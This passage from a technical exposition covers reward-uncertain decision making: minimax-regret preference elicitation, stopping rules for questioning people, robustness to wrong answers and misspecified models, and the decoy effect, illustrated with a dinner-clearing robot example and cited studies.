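The adversary must choose a reward function and a rival policy together, and the objective contains their product, which is not linear. If the reward function were fixed, finding the best rival policy would be ordinary planning, and if the rival were fixed, finding the worst reward function would be a linear program. Checking every corner of the feasible set is impractical, because separate bounds on 50 rewards produce 2⁵⁰ corners, more than a million billion.

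Regan and Boutilier first solved the adversary's problem as a mixed-integer program, with yes-or-no variables for the action that the rival policy takes in each state. They also tried a linear relaxation, which lets those variables take fractional values such as 0.4. The relaxation is much easier to solve, and the error in minimax regret was well under 10%. It also gives the adversary more freedom, so the largest loss in the relaxed problem is never below the true one, and a system can still report it as an upper limit on the loss.

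Another approach is to consider fewer rival policies. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) defines a policy as nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in the feasible set. The adversary's rival is always one of these, because for any reward function the loss is largest when measured against the best policy. In the dinner example, A and B are nondominated and C is not, so the adversary never needs C as a rival, though the robot may still choose it.

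With a complete list of nondominated policies, the adversary can solve one small linear program for each and take the largest result. On very small random problems, this took roughly a tenth of the time of the mixed-integer program. The list itself can be very long, however. Its length depends mostly on the number of unknown reward parameters, as the averages for problems with 64 states show:

| Reward parameters | Nondominated policies | Time to find them all |
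|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered much less. When the reward depended on only two yes-or-no features, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies from about 3 to 11. A designer who wants a worst-case guarantee can therefore use a fairly detailed model of the world, but has to keep the number of reward parameters small. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, develop methods for rewards that are sums of simpler parts and so need fewer parameters.

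*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) presents an algorithm that finds nondominated policies orders of magnitude faster than the 2010 method, in time proportional to their number. Long lists of these policies are therefore faster to compute, but the algorithm does not reduce how many policies they contain.

The system can also work with an incomplete list. Suppose that for every reward function in the feasible set, some policy on a shortlist comes within e of the best. Leaving out all the other rivals can then hide at most e of any policy's regret:

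true max regret ≤ max regret against the shortlist + e.

In Regan and Boutilier's 2010 tests, with six reward parameters, a shortlist of 300 policies was enough to bring the error in minimax regret below 2% for problems with 128 states, and 500 were enough for 256 states. Each calculation then took less than 0.4 seconds. Building the shortlist took up to two hours, but the system can do that before it starts asking questions.

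### When the computation keeps the system asking

For a guarantee, the system needs a value for e in the problem it actually faces, and a small average error in tests doesn't provide that. Regan and Boutilier (2011) show how to compute this value in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*. Each policy on the shortlist is the best of the shortlist in some region of the feasible set, and the shortlist's error within that region is largest at a corner. Their algorithm computes the optimal policy at every corner of these regions, adds to the shortlist the one that would reduce the largest error, and repeats. The largest error left at any corner is e. The system stops asking questions when its max regret against the shortlist, plus e, is within the tolerance.

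They tested this rule on a system that helps people with dementia through everyday tasks such as washing their hands. At each moment it can wait, give a prompt of some strength, or call a caregiver. Stronger prompts are more likely to work but take away more of the person's independence. The reward has twelve parameters, covering things such as finishing the task, delays and how intrusive each prompt is. A caregiver would have to supply them by answering questions.

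To keep each calculation under a second, the system could use only a shortlist of fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies. When the shortlist was fixed, the bound on regret stopped falling after about 40 questions, at roughly 18% of its initial value, because the shortlist was missing policies that mattered for this caregiver. With a tolerance of 10% of the initial bound, the system would never have stopped asking questions.

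The remedy was to revise the shortlist during the ten seconds or so that the caregiver might take to answer. Each answer shrinks the feasible set, so some policies on the shortlist are no longer optimal for any remaining reward function. The system replaces them with others that could still be optimal. With this change, it found an optimal policy and proved it optimal after about 60 questions, or five per parameter. The bound fell to 20% of its initial value after 12 questions, compared with almost 35 for the fixed shortlist.

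Many of the questions are therefore needed only to bring the bound all the way to zero. Someone who would accept a bound at 20% of its initial value could stop after a fifth of the questions. Computing time and questions are also partly interchangeable, since a better shortlist saved the caregiver more than 20 questions at that level.

### Comparing what a robot does

Work on decision processes also began to use comparisons. *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Weng and Zanuttini, 2013) combines step-by-step planning with questions to a tutor, who compares sequences of rewards. In robotics, Wilde and colleagues ask people which of two robot paths they prefer. The researchers also test whether focusing on regret takes more questions than trying to learn the weights.

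It matters how an experimenter measures progress in such a test. A common measure of weight error is based on the angle between the true and the estimated weights:

weight error = (1 − the cosine of the angle) / 2.

Suppose the dinner robot estimates w at 0.5 when it is really 1. The weight error, calculated with safety's fixed weight of 1 included, is 0.026. The robot picks A, which is the best method, so the person loses nothing. If the robot instead estimates w at 0.31 when it is really 0, the weight error is slightly smaller, at 0.022, but the robot again picks A and the person loses 6.

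Wilde and colleagues ask the person to compare the two paths with the largest combined regret, which is how bad the first path would be if the person's weights made the second optimal, plus how bad the second would be if their weights made the first optimal. They discount pairs that earlier answers make unlikely. They compared this method with the information rule of Bıyık and colleagues, over ten questions and 200 simulated runs for each of three tasks. The simulated people made errors according to the Bradley-Terry model.

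In a driving task with four features, the information rule learned the weights more accurately, but both rules led to equally good driving. In a version with more features, the regret rule brought the typical driving error close to zero by the eighth question. The information rule improved little after the sixth, and its typical error was still about 5% at the end.

In the third task, a mobile robot had to cross a building where a user had marked 18 areas as desirable or undesirable for robot traffic. Both rules learned the 19 weights equally badly, but with the regret rule nearly all runs had found the best path after five questions, while the information rule still had an average error of about 15% after eight. Five answers were too few to determine 19 weights, but they could identify the best of a small number of paths.

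The regret questions were also at least as easy to answer. In the four-feature driving task, simulated people answered 94% of them correctly, compared with 84% of the information rule's questions. Two paths with a large regret between them differ a lot in value, so the better path is easier to recognise.

In driving, path error in one situation also predicted the error in new situations better than weight error did, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.28. In the building, neither measure predicted the error in new situations, because you can learn little from one route about how a person feels about areas it doesn't pass through.

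These results show that choosing questions by regret can be efficient, but they do not include a worst-case guarantee. The robot asks a fixed number of questions and then follows the path that is best for its average estimate of the weights. Because the exact search is too hard, it also looks for the largest regret only among a sample of weights (200 in the driving tasks), so the true maximum could be higher.

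### Choosing comparisons for the worst case

*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) keeps the worst-case guarantee and uses comparisons. Its system asks a fixed number of questions, usually about ten, and chooses them to minimize the max regret of its final recommendation under the least helpful possible answers. It tolerates small inconsistencies in the answers, up to a limit on their total size.

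They also proved that, in the worst case, questions do not improve the maximin guarantee if the available options form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two options is also available. Under the least favourable weights, no option is then worth more than the value maximin already guarantees. If a person has those weights, their answers cannot raise the guarantee, however many questions the system asks.

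The visitation frequencies of policies form a convex set, so in the decision processes above, no question would improve the worst case for a maximin system that judged questions by their worst answers, just as with the maximin dinner robot. The argument does not work for regret. If the system learns that the person has the least favourable weights, it also learns that no better option was available, so the possible loss falls even though the worst possible value stays the same.

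Protecting against regret takes a lot of computation. Even with only two options to recommend, finding the worst-case result of a given set of questions is NP-hard. Vayanos and colleagues start with a few possible sequences of answers and add others when they affect the result. On small synthetic problems, choosing all the questions in advance took about 26 minutes on average. When the system can wait for each answer before choosing the next question, it looks only one question ahead.

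In simulations, this shortcut reduced the bound on regret to an average of 0.31, on a scale where 1 is the max regret before any questions. The best of four earlier methods averaged 0.41, and random questions averaged 0.54. Which questions were best also depended on the choice of rule. In another test, questions chosen for minimax regret gave a regret bound of 0.53, compared with 0.58 for questions chosen for maximin, but the maximin questions gave a higher guaranteed value, 0.84 compared with 0.75.

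Vayanos and colleagues then studied housing for homeless people in Los Angeles, where officials must weigh effectiveness against several kinds of fairness. They used records of 22,165 people to estimate how 25 allocation policies would perform on 17 measures. These included how many people would still have housing after a year, how outcomes would differ by race, age and gender, and how simple the policy was.

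The 25 policies allow 300 different comparisons. For 50 simulated officials who answered consistently, the system always recommended the best policy after seven comparisons. When answers were inconsistent, its recommendation was always among the top six. Seven comparisons are few for a decision this important. But the system chose from a short list of finished policies, so it didn't have to search through millions of policies, which is what makes decision processes hard to solve.

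### A stopping theorem for queries to a simulator

A guarantee is harder to prove when answers are noisy than when they are exact. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Learn*, study noisy answers in a setting where the learner must find a good policy without trying out actions in the real world. They prove that the learner stops after a finite number of queries, and they bound how far its policy can be from the best.

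In their setting, the learner starts with records of past decisions, such as a hospital's treatment records. For each query, it names a state and a time step, and a collaborator, perhaps a model of how physicians choose treatments, picks an action according to a fixed policy that may not be very good. A simulator then returns the resulting reward and next state. The learner therefore observes numerical rewards, with some randomness, rather than anyone's preferences, and it can't choose which action to observe.

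It works in rounds and aims for twice the accuracy in each. If the task has H steps and each reward is between 0 and 1, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner stops after finitely many queries and

loss of the policy returned in round k ≤ H / 2^(k−1).

For a task with eight steps and a tolerance of 0.1, the learner would need at most eight rounds, since 8/2⁷ is 0.0625, which is below the tolerance. It can stop earlier if only one candidate policy is left. Later rounds can be very long, because in hard cases halving the tolerance requires about four times as many queries. This guarantee resembles the loss-probability rule, but it needs no prior over reward functions.

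The learner may also stop without reaching its tolerance. If the collaborator never takes a particular action in some state, further queries will reveal nothing more about that action, and the old records may not be enough. The learner therefore checks whether unlimited queries would let it reach the tolerance. If not, it stops, and the guarantee covers only the accuracy it has reached. The dementia system with the fixed shortlist would have needed a check like this to avoid asking forever.

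The theorem applies to problems small enough to list in a table, with finite numbers of states, actions and steps, and it assumes that the collaborator's policy does not change. The main results also assume that the simulator matches reality, though Zhang and colleagues extend them to simulators with limited errors.

In one of their experiments, the method chose between two drugs for each of six types of cancer, using laboratory data on how cancer cells had responded. With the cancers weighted by how common they are, a practical version of the method had an acceptable policy in 89% of runs after about 800 queries, but it needed about 6,000 to certify one. The version that the theorem covers needed about 25 times as many. Certifying a policy thus takes many queries under a probabilistic guarantee too, and the gap between finding a good policy and proving it good was wider here than in Regan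 and Boutilier's experiments with exact answers.

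## What happens when the answers or the model of the person are wrong

Even after hundreds of questions, a proof that a policy is good depends on assumptions about the person. The minimax regret bound holds only if the person's true reward function is still in the feasible set. An expected loss is accurate only if the prior assigned that function a reasonable probability and the system's model of human error is realistic. Boutilier and colleagues, whose simulated users made no errors, wrote that their methods would have to handle people's typical errors before they could be widely used.

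### One wrong answer

Suppose people give the opposite of their real preference 10% of the time, whatever the question. The dinner robot starts by treating every w from 0 to 1 as equally likely and asks "A or B?". The person answers "A", the full tray.

| Rule | Result after the answer "A" | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, treating the answer as certain | A's max regret is 0 | Stops and picks A |
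| Minimax regret, allowing for any answer to be wrong | The smallest max regret is still 5 | Never stops |
| Expected loss, tolerance 1 | A's expected loss is 0.14 | Stops and picks A |
| Loss probability, tolerance 1, probability 0.9 | A is within the tolerance with probability 0.96 | Stops and picks A |

If the robot treats the answer as certain, it removes every w below 0.3 and reports that A cannot lose anything. If w is really 0, A loses 6. The posterior gives a more realistic figure. Out of 100 households, 70 have a w above 0.3, and 63 of those answer "A". Of the other 30, 3 answer "A" by mistake. B is therefore better for 3 of the 66 households that answer "A", or about 4.5%. Choosing A loses an average of 3 in those cases, so its expected loss is about 0.14.

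If the person answers "B", the first robot again reports a regret of zero, this time for B, and starts carrying plates one at a time. But 7 of the 34 households that answer "B" would be better off with A, by 7 on average and by as much as 14. B's expected loss is 1.44, which is more than the 0.9 the robot faced before it asked. The second robot's tolerance is 1, so it asks again.

Wrong answers can also contradict each other. If the person prefers A to B, w is at least 0.3, and if they then prefer C to A, w is at most 0.286. No w satisfies both, so the feasible set is empty and the robot cannot calculate regret, but the contradiction at least reveals that something is wrong. Efficient questioning often prevents such contradictions. Boutilier and colleagues point out that their *current solution* strategy never produces one, because as long as the minimax regret is above zero, either answer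 is consistent with some reward function in the set. The robot can therefore keep calculating regret, but a false answer goes unnoticed.

To catch mistakes, a system has to ask questions whose answers it already expects, but rules based on the value of the next answer discourage this. If a robot favored A before asking "A or B?" and then hears "A", repeating the question once has no value, even if the robot allows for errors. A second "A" would support the same choice, and a "B" would only cancel the first answer and return the robot to its starting beliefs, under which A was already best.

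The earliest answers need the most checking. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) reviews evidence that people's first few choices can be unstable and may not match what they prefer after making some decisions. A system that asks its most informative questions first relies most heavily on those choices.

### Making room for mistakes

Vayanos and colleagues keep the feasible set but loosen its constraints. When a person prefers p to q in answer number k, the system requires only that

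w·(f(p) − f(q)) ≥ −ε_k,

where the slack ε_k is zero or more and the slacks for all the answers add up to at most a budget Γ. With a budget of 2, the answer "A" means that 20w − 6 is at least −2, so w is at least 0.2 and A's max regret is 2 instead of 0. The contradictory answers above need a slack of only 0.1, because at w = 0.3 A and B are equally good and A is better than C by just 0.1. If the budget is too small to reconcile the answers, the set is still empty, which tells the designer that the budget or the model is wrong.

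To choose the budget, Vayanos and colleagues suppose that each time a person judges an option, its value to them shifts by a random amount with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ. For K questions and a required probability p, they suggest

Γ = 2σ√K × erf⁻¹(2p − 1),

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function for normal distributions. With σ = 1 and p = 0.95, the budget is 2.3 for one question and 5.7 for six. If the robot asks "A or B?" six times and always hears "A", the six answers have to share the 5.7, so A can lose at most 0.95. A tolerance of 1, which the robot met after one answer when it trusted the person completely, now takes six unanimous answers.

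In a long interview with enough close questions, the formula's budget can be too small and exclude the true weight. The budget grows with the square root of K because upward and downward shifts partly cancel, but the slack used up by wrong answers never cancels.

*Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) tests budgets from 0 to 1 in a system that uses maximin, and the value the system can guarantee falls as the budget rises.

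Slack suits people who hesitate between two similar options. Vayanos and colleagues count this as an advantage because it excludes unlikely errors and makes the system less cautious. But if a person with a w of 0 says "A" by a slip of the tongue, the system needs a slack of 6 to allow for it, and that much slack makes the answer worthless. For slips, a designer can instead limit how many answers may be wrong. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) describes a feasible set that allows a fixed share of the comparisons to be mistaken. The share has to be well above the error rate. If each of ten answers has a 10% chance of being wrong, more than one is wrong in 26% of interviews. To be safe in nearly 99% of interviews, the system has to allow for three wrong answers.

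Repeating a question also helps, as long as the errors are independent. At an error rate of 10%, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time and the majority of five 0.9%. But people repeat some mistakes. Suppose one person in 20 misunderstands the question and gives the same wrong answer every time, and nobody makes any other mistake. The chance that B is better then stays at 2.2% however often the person says "A". A robot that assumes independent errors at the 10% rate would put that chance at 0.06% after three such answers and keep lowering it.

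People may also change their minds. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked the same participants ten times over two weeks which patient should receive a kidney, using the same questions and varying only their order. Surveys of this kind usually ask once, which makes sense only if people would give the same answers later. If a person's answers differ because of a passing mood, it is sensible to average all ten, but if what the person wants has really changed, the system should rely on the latest ones.

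Wilde and colleagues keep every weight as a candidate but discount unlikely pairs by multiplying each pair's combined regret by the posterior probabilities of both weights. In the dinner example, with regret measured by subtraction, the pair w = 0 and w = 1 starts with a score of 20, which falls to 4.1 after one "A" and to 0.5 after two. Their robot assumed that people answer correctly 85% of the time. It still learned well when simulated people erred as the Bradley-Terry model describes, so a rough error model can be good enough for choosing questions.

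The discounted score is less useful for deciding when to stop, because it is no longer an amount the person could lose. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) also allows for inconsistent answers but calculates expected regret, which a designer can compare directly with a tolerance.

### When the model leaves something out

Suppose a baby is asleep next door and the person cares about noise, which the robot's model doesn't include. The noise takes 8 off the value of A, 3 off C and nothing off B. For someone with a w of 0.6, A is worth 4, B is worth 6 and C is worth 6.8.

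The robot asks about its two made-up methods, and the person truthfully prefers the fast one. The robot concludes that w is at least 0.5, so A has a maximum regret of 0 and is worth at least 10. If the robot allows for 10% errors, A's expected loss is only 0.18. Under minimax regret, expected loss and satisficing alike, the robot stops and picks A, which is in fact the worst of the three methods. The best is C, but under the model C is nobody's first choice.

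Questions about the real methods give some protection, because a person who pictures the full tray will probably think of the rattling plates. If the robot asks "A or B?", this person says "B", which implies that w is at most 0.3 and contradicts the first answer. If the robot treats answers as hard constraints, the feasible set is then empty, and the robot has to stop and reconsider.

A robot that allows for errors treats the contradiction as the result of careless answers. Suppose it assumes a 10% error rate, asks both questions equally often, and always gets the same answer to each. It ends up with a probability of 3/8 that w is below 0.3 and 5/8 that w is above 0.5. The expected loss of its best option stays at about 1.1, so with a tolerance of 1 it never stops asking. If it asks one question more often than the other, it becomes confident in whatever the answer to that question suggests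 about w.

Repetition can help a designer find the cause of a contradiction, because random slips average out, while a contradiction that persists suggests that the model is missing something. Wilde and colleagues mention unmodelled features and close calls as reasons for unexpected answers, but they represent both with the same fixed error probability, so their robot cannot distinguish them.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues, was an early attempt to prepare for omissions. A designer who writes a reward function with grass and dirt paths in mind may forget to mention lava. The paper's robot treats the function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the places they had in mind, and remains uncertain about anything those places did not contain. When it meets lava, it plans for the worst of the plausible rewards and goes around, provided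 it can tell lava from grass.

The problem is milder for the coffee robot of Merker and colleagues, whose model includes the features that the person neglected while teaching. The usual method starts from a posterior that is wrong about those features and uses its first questions to correct it. A stopping rule that relied on that posterior might have the robot act without asking those questions.

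Merker and colleagues' robot finds the neglected features by looking for inconsistencies in the demonstrations, then goes back to a flat prior for them. It also sets the weights of features that a language model classifies as irrelevant close to zero. In simulation, this improved learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

The method still needs a list of candidate features, and the language model may dismiss one that matters. When the robot tells people to look only at the neglected features, it interprets their answers as if they had ignored everything else, so those answers cannot correct a wrong dismissal.

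More data does not make up for this kind of error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that has to estimate the features of each course of action from an imperfect model of the world. Its bound on the error in the learned reward has one part for the limited number of comparisons and another for the mistaken features, and asking more questions reduces only the first part.

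The system can also have the right features but misunderstand how people choose. Many people underweight high probabilities in gambles. Suppose someone treats a 90% chance as if it were 71% and gives a guaranteed outcome a utility of 0.75. They will choose that outcome over a 90% chance of the best one. A system that asks standard gambles, as the prenatal-testing program did, then concludes that the guaranteed outcome is worth more than 0.9. This removes the true value of 0.75 from the feasible set, even though the person answered sincerely and would give the same answer again.

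*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* gives examples in which the person follows cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. If the system instead assumes expected utility or either of two other standard models, the set of possible preferences it builds can exclude the person's true ones.

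A weighted sum of features may also be the wrong form for the model of the person. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* cites a comparison of linear and nonlinear models of people's responses to moral dilemmas, in which exponential models often fitted best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes experiments on learning from demonstrations in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them.

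### When no number of answers is enough

Suppose the model is right and the person never makes a mistake, but the robot may ask only about its three ways of clearing plates. The person prefers A to both B and C, and C to B. The robot then has no questions left, and w could still be anything from 0.31 to 1. It can use A with no risk of regret, since A is best throughout that range.

The next day the robot has to serve soup. It can carry everything in one tureen, which is worth 10w, or bring one bowl at a time, which is worth 6. Since w could still be anywhere between 0.31 and 1, the max regret is 2.9 for the tureen and 4 for the bowls. With a tolerance of 1, a minimax-regret robot that can ask only about plates will never stop asking. If every remaining w is equally likely, the tureen's expected loss is 0.62, so an expected-loss robot with the same tolerance does stop. But the 0.62 depends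 on the prior over that range, which no answer about plates can confirm or correct. At a tolerance of 0.5 the expected-loss robot would never stop either, whereas a robot that weighs the value of each question against the burden of asking it would stop immediately.

A reward is partially identifiable when several reward functions fit all the available evidence. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much this matters for a particular use of the reward, which they call the application. An application consists of a set of possible choices and a loss for each choice under each reward function. Their robust choice is the one with the smallest worst-case loss across the reward functions that fit the evidence. If the application is choosing a policy and the loss is regret, this is the minimax-regret policy.

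They call the largest loss of the robust choice the uninformativeness of the feedback for that application. The answers about plates have an uninformativeness of 0 for clearing plates and 2.9 for serving soup.

Lazzati and Metelli object that most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and treat it as true. The real loss may be large, and these methods don't estimate it. If the uninformativeness is above the acceptable limit, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback. When none is available, the designer has to accept a weaker guarantee. A stopping rule based on a regret tolerance therefore also needs to test whether any question the system can still ask could lower the bound.

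The Rob-ReL algorithm handles a narrower application, estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value between the two policies, m and M, that fit the person's feedback, and reports the midpoint. This estimate can be wrong by at most (M − m)/2. Any other estimate could be wrong by more, because it would be further from either m or M.

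In an illustrative experiment, a simulated person called Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. These objects lie along a road, and one policy always steers right while the other always steers left. Alice's true preference for the first policy over the second is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the possible values for this preference ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL estimated it at the midpoint, 0.2, with a largest possible error of 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary reward function consistent with the feedback could have produced an error of up to 1.64.

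The range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback do not show which policy Alice prefers. The system could lose at most 0.62 by choosing the first policy and at most 1.02 by choosing the second. If it had to choose now, it would pick the first, which is correct in this case. With a tolerance of 0.5, however, it would have to ask for more feedback, because the possible loss of 0.62 is too high.

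Rob-ReL has a theoretical guarantee that, with a large enough finite number of samples, the error in its estimate is very likely to be at most the uninformativeness plus a small margin. But it treats each comparison as a hard constraint, so a false answer can rule out the true reward function.

People who make mistakes can reveal more than people who don't. Lazzati and Metelli's framework also covers feedback given as choice probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who picks A over B 98% of the time must value A by about 4 more than B, which puts w at about 0.5. Repeating a single question about plates enough times would be enough to identify w and decide how to serve the soup. Someone who always picks the better method reveals only that w is above 0.3.

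This works only if the error model is right. Suppose people pick the worse option 10% of the time, however far apart the options are. Everyone with a w above 0.3 then picks A 90% of the time. A robot that assumes the Bradley-Terry model concludes that w is 0.41 for all of them, and each further answer makes it more confident in that estimate. For a person whose w is actually 0.9, it serves the soup one bowl at a time and loses 3.

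### Stopping when the result looks good

A system that checks its results after every answer and stops when they look decisive may be stopping because of chance. The guarantee behind an ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes a number of observations fixed in advance and a single calculation. Each extra check is another opportunity for random variation to make the results look decisive, and a rule that stops the first time they do tends to stop on misleading results.

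Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated a leaderboard that ranked six equally accurate AI models by test scores, and checked the rankings 200 times as results came in. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

Posterior probabilities do not have this problem, provided that the prior and the error model are right. The system chooses each question, and decides whether to stop, using only the answers it already has. Those decisions add no information about w beyond the answers themselves, so

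posterior of w ∝ prior of w × the product, over all answers, of P(answer | question, w),

whether the system planned to ask two questions or stopped after two because the result looked good. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder showed this in a simulation that stopped when the odds for one of two hypotheses reached 10 to 1, or after 25 observations. The odds were still accurate.

De Heide and Grünwald (2017) show in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* that this result depends on Rouder having drawn the true values from the same prior that the analysis used. When they fixed the true value instead, the odds were somewhat inaccurate with a set number of observations. With early stopping, the odds were much less accurate and too high on average. Bayesian stopping is therefore reliable on average across people whose true values follow the prior, but not for each individual. *Optional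 Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) adds that the prior must not depend on when the system stops, a condition that several standard default priors violate.

Under the dinner robot's prior, 30% of people have a w below 0.3. If the true share is 80%, then after one answer of "A" the chance that B is better is 31% instead of 4.5%, and the expected loss is about 0.92 instead of 0.14. The robot then stops too early, as Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's system did when its prior understated the size of people's errors.

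Anytime-valid methods need no prior for their guarantee. At a 5% level, the probability of ever rejecting a true hypothesis is at most 5%, however often the system checks the data. The usual construction uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or worse, so the gambler can't expect to make money. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 5%, because otherwise a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would have more than one unit on average. This result is called Ville's inequality. A system that rejects the hypothesis only when the gambler reaches 20 units can therefore check the data any number of times and stay within the 5% limit.

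Khosravi and Huo build their rankings this way, but their method does not allow the evaluator to choose test items in response to earlier results. A system that chooses its next question from earlier answers needs a version such as the one described by Clerico, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis*. It covers the Bradley-Terry model, among others. After choosing each question, the system gives a probability to each possible answer, and then hears the real one. For every w it calculates

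the product of the probabilities the system gave to the answers it heard / the product of the probabilities of those answers if w is true.

If w is true, each answer multiplies this ratio by 1 on average, so the ratio's expected value stays constant. The system drops any w whose ratio reaches 20, and there is at least a 95% chance that it never drops the true w during the interview.

Suppose the dinner robot gets wrong answers 10% of the time and its predictions start by treating A and B as equally likely to be better. After one "A", the ratio for every w below 0.3 is 0.5/0.1 = 5. After a second "A", the ratio is 41, and the robot drops all of these values. A is best for every remaining w, so the max regret is 0 and the robot can stop. In general, the robot stops when one method is two answers ahead. It asks 2.4 questions on average and picks the wrong method for one person in 82, whatever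 their w. Minimax regret then has a guarantee that allows for wrong answers and doesn't need a prior over w.

With many weights, the system needs more evidence before it can drop a reward function, and the evidence required grows slowly with the number of comparisons. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses a stopping threshold that grows at most with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the evidence grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, it eventually passes the threshold. But when two options tie for the last place in the top k, the evidence may never separate them and the system may never stop. A system with a regret tolerance can stop because either option is acceptable.

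Anytime-valid methods protect against lucky streaks, but they still need a correct model of people's errors. If people answer wrongly 30% of the time and the robot assumes 10%, stopping when one option leads by two answers picks the wrong option for about 16% of people, more than three times the 5% limit the robot reports.

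## How regret changes with the list of options and the scale of reward

A minimax-regret system can change its choice when nothing about the person has changed, even if the person answers truthfully and the system models them correctly. Regret compares an option with the best one on the list, so adding or removing options can change it. Max regret also compares losses under different reward functions, so it depends on how each function is scaled. Critics have argued since the 1950s that a decision rule is incoherent if its choice depends on rejected options.

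### An option that the robot never picks

Suppose the dinner robot finds some tea towels and gains a fourth method, D, in which it wraps every piece before carrying it. D has a speed score of −18 and a safety score of 18, so it is worth 18 − 18w. Someone with a w of 0 would now lose 16 if the robot used the half-full trays (C), up from 4 without D. The max regrets become 18 for A, 14 for B, 16 for C and 20 for D, so the robot switches from C to B and carries the plates one at a time, although it has learned nothing new about the person. The switch is odd because, with D available, B is not the best method for any w.

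Other changes to the list have different effects. Let option E be a reckless dash with a speed score of 27 and a safety score of −1, worth 27w − 1.

| Methods available | Minimax regret picks | Its max regret | Highest average value if every w is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | A | 2 | A |
| A, B, C | C | 5 | A |
| A, B, C, D | B | 14 | A |
| A, B, C, E | A | 6 | E |
| A, B, C, D, E | C | 16 | E |

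A method's average value doesn't depend on the other methods, so if a robot chooses the method with the highest average, adding a method to the list changes its choice only if it chooses the added one. Under minimax regret, the robot can choose any of the three original methods, depending on which rejected methods are also on the list.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, prove that any option that is the sole best one in some scenario (here, under some reward function) can be made the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable option to the list. The added option should be far better than all the others in that scenario and poor in every other scenario. It then raises every existing option's regret in that scenario by the same large amount, so the option that used to be best there has the smallest maximum regret.

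Anderson and Zachary are concerned that in public planning a firm could propose a decoy, an option that would not be built but changes which others are. Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to help decide which reinforcements of the electricity network to start. In one of their examples, a planner can build any combination of three projects, X, Y and Z, whose costs add up. Minimax regret selects Y alone. If Z is withdrawn, it selects both X and Y, so Z determines whether X goes ahead even though the planner would never build Z. Measuring regret from the median outcome instead of the best one makes such decoys less effective, but a choice close to the median can still fall far short of the best.

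Comparing options two at a time can also produce a circular ranking. Suppose P is worth 2, 1 and 0 under three reward functions, Q is worth 0, 2 and 1, and R is worth 1, 0 and 2. P is worth up to 2 more than Q and at most 1 less, so minimax regret ranks P above Q. For the same reason, it ranks Q above R and R above P. A policy search that tried the three in turn and kept the winner of each pair would always finish with the one it tried last.

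### The objection and the axioms

The statistician Herman Chernoff thought that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gives the example of a customer who violates this principle by telling the butcher that, since there are geese, he will have a duck instead of a chicken. In their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa describe a diner who orders salmon in preference to steak, then switches to steak on hearing that the restaurant also serves snails and frog's legs. The diner may have a good reason to switch, since a kitchen that can cook snails can probably cook a steak well. The dinner robot has no such reason, because finding tea towels gives it no information about w.

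Savage, who proposed minimax regret, agreed that it would be absurd to say the rule picks the best option. He defended it as a rule of thumb for cases where probabilities are too vague to use. He argued that following a rule that always ranks options consistently and, when comparing two options, ignores any circumstances in which they turn out the same amounts to using probabilities.

Anderson and Zachary prove a similar result for rules based on regret. Changing a third option can add the same amount to two options' regrets under one reward function. If such a change never reverses how the rule ranks the two, and the rule is continuous and never ranks an option higher for having more regret, then it must rank options by a weighted sum of their regrets. The weights act as probabilities, so the rule minimizes expected loss.

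The probabilities that would justify a minimax-regret choice also change with the list. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, stress that the least favourable prior belongs to a particular decision problem and is not a belief that the decision maker brings to it. That prior gave a w of 1 a probability of 30% with methods A, B and C on the list, and gives it 47% with D added, even though a drawer of tea towels is no evidence that the person is more likely to be in a hurry.

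The mathematician John Milnor took a more systematic approach. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied several rules for choosing without probabilities by asking which basic principles, or axioms, each one satisfies. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, set out a version of his later results. The axioms that separate the rules look like this when the unknown is a reward function:

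| Axiom | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry: no reward function counts for more than another | Yes | Yes | Only with equal probabilities |
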